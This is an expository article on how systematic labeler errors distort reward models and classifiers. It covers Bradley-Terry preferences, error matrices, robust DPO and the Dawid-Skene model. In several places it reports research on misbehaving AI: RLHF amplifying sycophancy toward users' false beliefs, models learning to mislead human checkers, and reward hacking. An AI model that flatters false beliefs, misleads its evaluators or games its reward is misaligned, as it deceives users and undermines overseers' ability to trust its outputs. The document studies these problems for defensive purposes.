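# Learning from systematically mistaken labelers by modeling their errors

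## What it means for labelers to be systematically wrong

Most machine learning systems learn what counts as a good output from examples that somebody has judged. For example, a radiologist marks tumours on scans, or a contractor picks the better of two chatbot replies. Increasingly, one language model grades another. A labeler is any person or system that supplies such a judgment, for training or evaluation. The observed label is the labeler's judgment. The true label is the judgment that would be correct by the standard the task is meant to capture, and in most projects nobody has it.

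A learner with enough data can average out random differences between observed and true labels, but if the differences follow a pattern, it learns the pattern as though it were part of the task. Researchers in crowdsourcing, survey statistics, image classification and reward learning have all worked on describing the pattern explicitly and then correcting for it.

### From judgments to a trained model

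Suppose a classifier assigns each technical answer a probability q of being labeled "correct". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all answers of −log q for those that labelers marked correct and −log(1 − q) for the rest. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the loss is lowest when q equals the share of labelers who would call that answer correct. The calculation never uses the true label. If 70% of labelers accept a certain kind of wrong answer, a perfectly trained classifier assigns that kind of answer a q of 0.7.

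People often find it easier to compare than to score. Few could defend giving an essay 6.3 out of 10, but most can say which of two essays is better. So the labeler sees two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one, and developers use the picks to train a reward model, a model that scores an AI system's outputs. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

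P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the labeler's choices follow reward differences. When A's reward is one unit higher than B's, a labeler with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time and a labeler with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) lets β range from zero to infinity, so a labeler is at worst random. But *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) restricts β to between −1 and 1, where a negative value describes a labeler who tends to choose the worse response.

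Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the resulting loss is cross-entropy, with the preferred response as the positive class. According to the guide, the standard model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter which labeler made the comparison.

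Two properties of the formula matter for everything that follows. The first is that the data do not fully determine the rewards. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The zero point of the rewards is not identifiable, because adding 5 to every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Their scale is not identifiable separately from β, because doubling every reward while halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless, and Shejole and colleagues resolve it by convention, centering the rewards and fixing their typical size at one.

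The other property is harmful because, for any positive β, the model makes the better response the more likely choice. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model fits this by giving the wrong answer a reward about 0.85 higher. A low β can account for carelessness, but a mistake that most labelers share ends up in the learned reward.

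In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations, train a reward model on comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to its starting point, because the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

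The penalty limits the damage but does not remove it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions in which the user voices a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the top-scoring response from ever larger batches made agreement with the false belief more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others.

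### Four kinds of discrepancy

Observed labels can depart from an answer key, or from one another, for reasons that call for quite different remedies.

Random slips, such as a tired reviewer clicking "correct" when they meant "incorrect", are the mildest kind of labeling error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them with a single number η, the probability that the labeler pays attention to the item. An attentive labeler picks the first response with probability p, the share of the population that prefers it, and an inattentive one flips a coin, so the first response wins with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. With η = 0.8 and p = 0.9, that is 0.82. Inattention pulls the probability toward one half but never past it, so the response that most people prefer still wins most of the comparisons. The paper also cites reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets,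 though that figure probably includes the other kinds of error described below as well as slips.

Labelers' errors are systematic when their direction or frequency depends on what is being judged. The main subject here is systematic errors that many labelers share. Often these labelers hold a false belief, but sometimes they simply rely on a misleading cue. For example, reviewers who do not know a field well may take an assured tone as a sign of knowledge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without showing the instruction to the crowdworkers who checked the answers. They then carefully annotated 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors overall than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answers were assertive and smaller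 when they were cautious. The researchers admit that their own annotations are not a neutral standard, but a general difference in strictness would not explain why the gap changed with tone.

Some errors are specific to one labeler. For example, a reviewer who learned an old version of a programming language may reject every answer that uses the newer syntax. Other labelers don't share the mistake, so their disagreement exposes it, and having many labelers reduces its effect, unless that reviewer labels most of the answers on that language.

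Finally, labelers may differ in their values, which is not an error. Two reviewers can agree that an answer is correct and very short, but one likes it that way and the other wants an explanation. There may be no single true label for such a comparison, and a method that "corrects" one of the reviewers discards a preference. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews the research behind this view, including Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people still disagree about what one sentence implies about another, no matter how many ratings researchers collect.

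Real data do not come sorted into these four kinds. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Their disagreement looks like a clash of values, but a clearer question might resolve it. Ghafouri and colleagues also show that ratings that look careless can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Dropping the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. There was no answer key for harm, so it is unclear which verdicts were right, but noise around a common center would not produce a 13-point gap.

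### Why more labels cure slips and leave shared mistakes

As a running example, suppose reviewers judge whether technical answers are correct, and half the answers are. The reviewers accept 90% of the correct answers. They also accept 40% of the wrong ones, because confident wording persuades them. Out of 100 answers, they accept 45 of the 50 correct ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, or 65% in all.

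If "more labels" means more answers with one reviewer each, the extra labels only make the estimate of the 65% acceptance rate more precise. With a million labels, the estimate would be 65.0%, but the share of correct answers would still be 50%.

It could also mean having more reviewers judge each answer, with the majority deciding. Whether this helps depends on where the 40% comes from. If every reviewer has an independent 40% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, the majority of a large panel will usually reject it. At the opposite extreme, 40% of the wrong answers use confident wording, and every reviewer accepts those and rejects the others. Adding reviewers then doesn't help, because they all give the same verdicts.

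| Reviewers per answer | Wrong answers accepted if reviewers err independently | Wrong answers accepted if all follow the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 40% |

A single reviewer's record looks the same in both cases. The running example is close to the second extreme because everyone who reads an answer sees the same wording. In general, as more reviewers judge an answer, the share who accept it approaches the probability that a random reviewer accepts it. If that probability is above one half for a wrong answer, a larger panel is more likely to accept it by majority vote.

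In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state that rater errors in reward learning average out as the dataset grows if they are independent across raters and centered on a stable preference. A persistent shift in one direction remains, even when the raters never influence one another. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions cause such a shift by changing raters' judgment. This has not been confirmed, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

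### How much labelers disagree

Aggregating labels sometimes works well. In a study of hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of them. The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with each other, as you would expect if much of their disagreement were independent noise around a sound judgment. But an expert who shared the crowd's misconceptions would produce the same numbers.

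Preference data look worse. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Jha also looked at only the 2,885 items on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Even on these, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound, since unanimous items are presumably easier. These figures are not error rates, because they mix all four kinds of discrepancy and don't show that the experts were right.

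### Three possible responses

The first option is to train on the labels as they are. This takes little effort and is often good enough when the errors are slips. It can also be good enough when only an average matters. Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref identically, but estimates that with ten chatbots spread over the same range of scores, switching from one group of labelers to the other would change the ranking 86% of the time. Averaging protects reward models less, because they learn from individual comparisons.

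Another option is to improve the labelers by training them, giving them more time or better tools, or hiring different ones. Experience alone may not improve them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI advisor. When participants never learned the correct answers, as in most labeling jobs, an advisor that was wrong every time persuaded them in 48% of the conversations. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on it only 21% of the time.

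The remaining option is to model the errors. An error model states explicitly how observed labels arise from true ones, or from the labeler's beliefs and values. In the running example, the two acceptance rates, 90% and 40%, are a crude but complete error model, and anyone who knows them can calculate the true 50% from the observed 65%.

Those rates have to be estimated first, and acceptance counts alone are not enough to do that. An acceptance rate of 65% could come from the reviewers described above or from flawless reviewers judging a batch in which 65% of the answers are correct. The share of correct answers is therefore not identifiable, in the sense introduced earlier, from one reviewer's verdict per answer. Telling these cases apart requires extra information, most directly a set of gold labels, which come from a costly procedure that the project trusts to give the true answer. For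 QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, three to five people without a time limit determined the correct choice for each question.

An error model can also be misspecified, meaning that its assumptions rule out the process that produced the labels. A model that gives every wrong answer a 40% chance of acceptance is misspecified if acceptance really depends on wording. It may still recover the overall share of correct answers while misjudging individual ones, but it goes out of date as soon as the wording changes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where people had three minutes to check a small language model's answers to QuALITY questions. Before RLHF, the checkers accepted 41% of the wrong answers, almost exactly the rate in the running example. After RLHF against a reward model that imitated human evaluations,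 they accepted 65%, although the language model had become barely more accurate. An error model calibrated on the answers from before RLHF would have badly underestimated the checkers' errors afterward.

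## Correcting labels with a known error matrix

The reviewers' two acceptance rates are an error model for a task with two labels. An error matrix, usually written T, extends the idea to any number of labels. It has a row for each true label and a column for each observed label, and the entry T_ij is the probability that a labeler gives label j to an item whose true label is i. Papers on label noise call it a noise transition matrix, and papers on crowdsourcing often call a single labeler's version a confusion matrix. For the reviewers, T is:

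| True label | Observed "correct" | Observed "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Using one matrix for all items relies on the strong assumption that, given the true label, nothing else about the item affects the chance of a mistake. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) call this an approximation, which they think is useful when classes are so alike (dog breeds, for example) that non-experts confuse them whichever photo they see. The assumption is false for reviewers who fall for confident wording, but we suppose for now that it holds because this makes the algebra easiest to follow.

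### Solving for the true share

An item can arrive at observed label j from any true label, so the probability of j is a sum over the possibilities:

P(observed = j | x) = Σ_i P(true = i | x) · T_ij

Here x stands for everything the learner can see about the item. The same equation holds for a whole batch if we drop the x. If π is the share of correct answers, the reviewers accept a share 0.90π + 0.40(1 − π), or 0.40 + 0.50π. Setting this equal to the observed 0.65 and solving gives

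π = (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In their terms, the reviewers are a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 (the share of true cases it detects) and a specificity of 0.60 (the share of non-cases it correctly marks negative).

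The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.50 doubles the standard error. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for the acceptance rate and 3.0 points for the corrected share. Reducing the latter to 1.5 points takes 4,000 answers. The closer the two acceptance rates are to each other, the smaller the divisor and the more the correction increases the standard error.

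That calculation treats the two rates as exact. If they are instead estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers with gold labels, the standard error rises to 6.5 points, according to the variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues. Even unlimited ordinary labels would only reduce it to 5.7 points. If the 200 gold-labeled answers were a random sample of the same batch, counting the correct ones would give a standard error of 3.5 points. For estimating a single share, the correction is therefore most useful when the gold labels come from an earlier batch or another project.

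Edwards and colleagues work through such a case from an East African health study, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for error rates from a separate validation study lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance arises because the specificity estimate is based on only 32 uninfected people.

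The formula can also return impossible values. If the reviewers accepted only 30% of a new batch, the estimated share of correct answers would be −20%. In a large batch, this means that the assumed rates do not apply. But this check is weak, because any acceptance rate between 40% and 90% gives a possible value whether or not the assumed rates hold.

### Labels that are wrong more often than right

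The correction does not require labelers to be right most of the time. Suppose that reviewers accept 20% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. In a batch where half the answers are correct, they accept 45%, and the formula still recovers the true share of correct answers, (0.45 − 0.70) / (0.20 − 0.70) = 0.50. Similarly, if a labeler is known to give the wrong verdict 90% of the time, reversing every verdict produces labels that are 90% accurate.

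With two labels and equal error rates, verdicts are useless only when the error rate is exactly one half, which makes each verdict a coin flip. When the error rates differ, verdicts are useless if labelers accept correct and wrong answers at the same rate. A reviewer who accepts 80% of both is right 68% of the time in a batch where 80% of the answers are correct, but the verdicts carry no information about any particular answer, and the divisor in the formula is zero. With more than two labels, the equivalent condition is that T has no inverse.

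Someone has to know whether the labelers do better or worse than chance, because a dataset with 10% of its labels reversed looks identical to one with the opposite true labels and 90% reversed. Most work on error matrices therefore assumes that labels are more accurate than chance.

### Training a classifier through the matrix

A learner usually needs to judge individual answers, which is harder than estimating a share, and it has one observed label for each. If p is the probability that an answer with features x is correct, the output of a classifier trained on the raw labels converges to 0.40 + 0.50p, the probability that a reviewer would accept the answer. If the classifier calls an answer correct whenever this output exceeds 0.50, it does so for every answer with p above 0.20.

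The ranking of the answers stays the same, however, because 0.40 + 0.50p rises with p. Moving the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.65 recovers the right decisions. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved this for any pair of error rates that sum to less than one, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which concerns telescope recordings of cosmic particles, likewise states that a classifier trained on noisy labels offers the same trade-offs between hits and false alarms as one trained on clean labels, if both reflect the true probabilities. So for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers, constant error rates only reduce statistical precision.

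A cutoff is not enough when there are many classes, or when the developer needs the probabilities themselves. There are two standard ways to build T into training.

**Backward correction** changes the loss. Let L_c be the classifier's loss on an answer if the true label is "correct", which is −log q, and let L_w be its loss if the true label is "wrong", −log(1 − q). Ordinary training charges L_c for an accepted answer and L_w for a rejected one. Backward correction multiplies these two losses by the inverse of T, which for the reviewers gives

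accepted answer: 1.2 · L_c − 0.2 · L_w

rejected answer: 1.8 · L_w − 0.8 · L_c

The negative weights cancel the labeling errors on average. Reviewers accept a correct answer 90% of the time and reject it 10% of the time, so its expected corrected loss is 0.9(1.2L_c − 0.2L_w) + 0.1(1.8L_w − 0.8L_c), which equals L_c. The same calculation for a wrong answer gives L_w. So for any classifier, the corrected loss has the same expected value as the loss on true labels. This makes the method consistent, meaning that with more data it converges on the classifier that true labels would have produced. Natarajan and colleagues derived the two-class version and showed that its error bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 0.10 − 0.40), the same doubling as before. Patrini and colleagues extended it to any number of classes.

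However, the corrected loss can be negative. As q approaches 1 on an accepted answer, L_w goes to infinity and the corrected loss goes to minus infinity. In a large dataset, rejected answers of the same kind counteract this. But a network that can memorize individual answers can lower its loss without limit by becoming more and more certain of each label, including the mistaken ones. The inverse is also unstable when the rows of T are similar. If the acceptance rates were 55% and 45%, the weights would be 5.5 and −4.5, and the loss would be a small difference between large numbers. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which means treating the labelers as more reliable than they are.

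**Forward correction** changes the prediction rather than the loss. The network outputs q, its probability that the answer is correct. During training, the code uses T to convert q into a predicted acceptance rate of 0.40 + 0.50q, then compares that rate with the observed label. The loss is −log of the rate for an accepted answer and −log of one minus the rate for a rejected one. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses q directly.

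With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predicted acceptance rate converges to the real one. Each acceptance rate corresponds to only one value of q, so q converges to the true probability. This guarantee is weaker than the one for backward correction because it covers only the best classifier, not the loss of every classifier. But the loss never falls below zero, and the loss on an accepted answer never exceeds 0.92, which limits the effect of any one mistaken acceptance. Forward correction still works poorly when the rows of T are close together, because the loss then barely changes with q.

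Patrini and colleagues compared the methods on image datasets after changing 60% of the labels in certain classes to the label of one similar class. The table gives the percent accuracy on clean test images.

| Training | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 object classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 object classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 97.9 | 87.8 | 68.5 |
| Altered labels, no correction | 53.0 | 57.6 | 17.1 |
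| Backward, true T | 93.0 | 75.2 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true T | 97.3 | 84.5 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated T | 64.9 | 74.8 | 15.9 |

In CIFAR-100 the alteration affected every class, so 60% of the training labels were wrong, yet forward correction with the true matrix lost almost no accuracy. In theory, backward correction should do equally well with unlimited data. Patrini and colleagues suspect that it did worse because of the matrix inversion or difficulty optimizing the altered loss.

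Those errors followed T by construction. The same paper used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos with real labeling errors. The researchers estimated T by comparing curated labels for 50,000 photos with the original ones. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 curated photos alone reached 75.2%, and training on the million with forward correction and then on the curated photos reached 80.4%. The researchers did not try training an uncorrected network further on the curated photos, so it's unclear how much of the final gain came from the matrix.

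### Flip rates in preference data

A comparison between two responses also has two possible labels, "the first is better" and "the second is better". If the responses are shown in random order and the order doesn't affect labelers, both rows of T must have the same error rate, so a single flip rate ε determines the whole matrix.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built such a flip rate into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as the log of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, times a constant. Let m be the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The ordinary DPO loss is L(m) = −log σ(m), and the robust version is

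[(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is backward correction again. At ε = 0.1, the loss is 1.125 · L(m) − 0.125 · L(−m). Label smoothing, an older heuristic, uses 0.9 · L(m) + 0.1 · L(−m), which adds the second term instead of subtracting it. Smoothing makes the model less sure of every recorded preference, and it stops widening the gap between two responses once the predicted preference reaches 90%. The robust loss has a larger gradient than ordinary DPO on every pair, including the reversed ones, so it depends on the correctly recorded majority to outweigh them.

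The bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of comparisons needed grows by the square of that factor. This means 1.6 times as many comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

To test the method, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and reversed 40% of the training comparisons. Mean reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the robust loss, the same as with clean data. Applying the correction to a reward model before reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. They also considered the forward version, but set it aside without testing it because its expected loss differs from the clean one. By the theorem of Patrini and colleagues, it should still lead to the right model given enough data, and it would avoid the unbounded loss.

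They then tested the robust loss on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Nobody knows the flip rate there, so they tried four values of ε and kept the best, 0.1. With Llama-2-7b, the robust loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. This shows that ε = 0.1 is a useful setting, but it doesn't measure how often the labelers were wrong.

A single flip rate below one half describes slips, and is equivalent to the attention model from the previous section with η = 1 − 2ε. When labelers share a mistake, correcting for slips makes the estimate worse. Suppose again that 70% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Correcting for ε = 0.1 raises the estimated "true" preference for the wrong answer to (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 75%. To get this pair right, the developer would need to know that the flip rate is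 above one half for comparisons like this one and low for others. So for comparisons, unlike for single answers, even a perfectly estimated matrix cannot represent a shared mistake unless the matrix varies with the item.

### Where the matrix comes from

The direct way to estimate T is to have the labelers label items that already have gold labels and count how often they choose each label. Each row of T is the distribution of the labels they gave to items with a particular true label. The gold items must resemble those in the main dataset, or the estimated rates will not apply to it, and there must be enough gold items for each rare label. With 14 clothing categories, there are 182 separate rates to estimate.

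Another approach uses anchor points, which are items whose true class is nearly certain. For the reviewers, a classifier trained on raw labels predicts an acceptance rate of 0.40 + 0.50p, which is never below 0.40 and equals 0.40 only for answers that are certainly wrong. So the lowest predicted acceptance rate in the dataset estimates the reviewers' false acceptance rate, and the highest, 0.90, estimates how often they accept correct answers. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, used this bound to estimate error rates without gold labels. Patrini and colleagues generalized the method. They train a network on the raw labels, find the item it most confidently assigns to each class, and use the predicted probabilities for that item as that class's row of T. They then train again with the correction.

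This requires two things that the observed labels cannot confirm. First, every class must have items that certainly belong to it, called anchor points. If even the most obviously wrong kind of answer had a 20% chance of being correct, the estimated false acceptance rate would be 50% instead of 40%. Second, the network must predict the observed labels accurately at the extremes, which Patrini and colleagues consider harder to justify. If it doesn't, correction can make results worse. In the last row of the table, forward correction with an estimated matrix did slightly worse than no correction on CIFAR-100, which has few images per class. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) also calls the anchor-point assumption strong and hard to check.

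Anchor points fail completely in the version of the running example where reviewers accept every confidently worded wrong answer and reject all other wrong answers. The lowest acceptance rate is then 0%, so the method's estimate is that reviewers never accept a wrong answer.

Some methods need neither gold labels nor anchor points. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss that does not require the error rates, and comparing several labelers' verdicts on the same items can reveal each labeler's error matrix, as the next section explains.

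### When the matrix varies with the item

If labelers' errors depend on an item's wording, the natural response is to use an error matrix T(x) that varies with the item x. Because T(x) can describe any pattern of mistakes, the observed labels cannot determine it.

A 65% acceptance rate fits flawless reviewers as well as fallible ones, and this ambiguity now arises separately for every kind of answer. With 100 kinds of answers and one fixed matrix, there are 100 acceptance rates and 102 unknowns, which are the share of correct answers within each kind and the two error rates. Two anchor points supply the missing information. If every kind has its own matrix, there are still only 100 acceptance rates but 300 unknowns. Li and colleagues state the general result that T(x) is not identifiable from observed labels alone without additional assumptions.

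Researchers have proposed several assumptions about T(x). Xia and colleagues assume that errors come from parts of items, so they model T(x) as a weighted average of a few fixed matrices, with weights that depend on which parts the item contains. For technical answers, there might be one matrix for code and another for prose. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022), Cheng, Liu and colleagues object that this form is too simple to fit many real patterns of error.

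They instead propose smoothness, meaning that similar items should have similar matrices. Their training objective penalizes the squared difference between the matrices of neighboring items that share an observed label. They argue that, with unlimited data, this determines T(x) uniquely. But smoothness alone cannot do that, because a matrix that describes flawless labelers is the same for every item, so it incurs no penalty, and it fits any set of observed labels.

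The method is unsuitable when nearly all labelers make the same mistake, because it first extracts a set of items whose true labels it can infer with confidence. The usual filter keeps items for which one observed label is very probable. This works if labelers are mostly right about every kind of item. But if nearly all of them accept a confident wrong answer, the filter keeps it as a correct one, and the method then learns that labelers judge such answers accurately.

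When many labelers each judge a few items, the matrix may depend on the labeler too. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) calculate that with two possible labels, 10,000 answers and three reviewers per answer, at least 120,000 matrix entries must be estimated from 30,000 labels. They assume that similar labelers make similar mistakes. Their method first fits one network to the errors of all the labelers together, then adjusts its last layer for each labeler, and finally refines each estimate using the labelers with the most similar adjustments. This makes good use of sparse labels, but the method starts from the same kind of filtered items, so it also misses mistakes that nearly every labeler makes.

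### Reward models with and without matrices

Error matrices come from image classification, and recent work on reward models has mostly moved away from them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimating them can be "brittle" in high-dimensional reward modeling because the right matrix is mathematically hard to identify. It also objects that many corrections assume one error rate for all items of a class, even though labelers disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

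An automatic error detector flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of five preference datasets, 39% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and 48% in SHP, another large collection of human judgments. Some flagged labels may be correct, since the detector may be unable to predict difficult judgments. But if every SHP label really had a 48% chance of being flipped, robust DPO would need roughly 500 times as many comparisons as with clean data, according to its sample-size formula.

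For their main experiment, they took the three datasets with few flags, converted the scores to two classes and flipped some of the training labels. They then trained a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the unaltered test labels that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
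| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction, one matrix | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Smooth T(x), from Cheng and colleagues | 0.175 | 0.428 | 0.712 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Although both matrix methods are brittle, they beat no correction on all three datasets, and the one that lets errors vary with the item did better. But the label flips were simulated, which made them easier to correct than real mistakes would be.

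Pan and colleagues' own method leaves some items out of training instead of using an error matrix. It matches labeled responses to the reward model's predictions, with a high penalty when two responses are similar in meaning but the label and the prediction disagree, and drops the items with the highest penalties. The developer chooses what fraction to keep. The best choice is roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, so the method still depends on one number from the error model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.745 on the safety benchmark HarmBench after they fine-tuned it with the resulting reward model, compared with 0.727 with an uncorrected one.

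The method finds labels that differ from those of similar items. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern. For example, if reviewers accept every confident wrong answer, their labels for those answers all agree, so the method keeps them.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, target systematic biases more directly, especially reward models' tendency to favor long or stylish responses. They express the reward as a sum of non-negative factors and use a prior that pushes most factors toward zero, hoping to remove superficial cues. They report that this reduces reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward model. But the comparisons contain no information that length or confidence is a bad reason to prefer a response. If labelers reliably reward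 a confident tone, a single factor for tone explains many of their choices, and a prior that favors few factors gives no reason to discard it.

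## Estimating each labeler's errors from disagreement

A project without gold labels can estimate how often each labeler errs if several labelers judge the same items. If labelers A and B usually agree and labeler C often disagrees with both, C is probably the one making mistakes. Dawid and Skene built a statistical model on this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They developed it for patient records, where the true condition is often unknown. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

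### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody sees, and that a share π_t of the items have true label t. Each labeler j has their own error matrix T^(j), laid out like the single matrix in the previous section. The model also assumes that labelers' errors are independent given the true label. For example, if an answer is wrong, B is no more likely to accept it when A has accepted it.

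The probability of all the labels that item i received is then

P(labels of item i) = Σ_t π_t · Π_j T^(j)(t, y_ij)

where y_ij is labeler j's label and the product covers only the labelers who judged the item. Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the shares and error matrices that make the likelihood as high as possible.

### Weighing the votes

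Suppose first that we already know the error matrices. Labeler A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, whatever the true label, and half of all answers are correct. A accepts an answer, while B and C reject it. If the answer is correct, these verdicts have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is wrong, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is correct, so A's minority verdict has a 0.8 probability of being right.

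Each vote multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a fixed factor. A's acceptance contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each rejection contributes 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so the three votes together multiply the odds by 9 × (2/3)² = 4. It would take rejections from six labelers like B to outweigh A's acceptance. If only 20% of answers were correct, the starting odds would be 1 to 4, and the same three votes would make them even.

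When a labeler's error rates differ between the classes, acceptances and rejections carry different weights. The reviewers in the running example accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a rejection divides them by 6. If the reviewers' errors were independent, an answer with two acceptances and one rejection would have a 46% chance of being correct.

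### The expectation-maximization algorithm

In practice we know neither the true labels nor the error matrices. If we had the true labels, we could estimate the matrices by counting, and if we had the matrices, we could calculate the probability of each true label as above. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Give each item a provisional probability for every possible true label, usually the share of its labelers who chose that label.
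2. Set each π_t to the average probability of label t. Estimate each labeler's matrix by counting, with fractions. An answer that is correct with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a wrong one.
3. Use the new shares and matrices to recalculate each item's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". But the method can stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different solution would. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, instead proposed calculating a good starting point before running EM.

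Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fitted this kind of model to the verdicts of three radiologists. Each radiologist had looked for thickening of the lungs' lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. At least two of the three saw it in 76 of the men.

| | Missed by radiologist 1 | Missed by radiologist 2 | Missed by radiologist 3 | Men affected |
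|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the majority as correct | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 5.4% |

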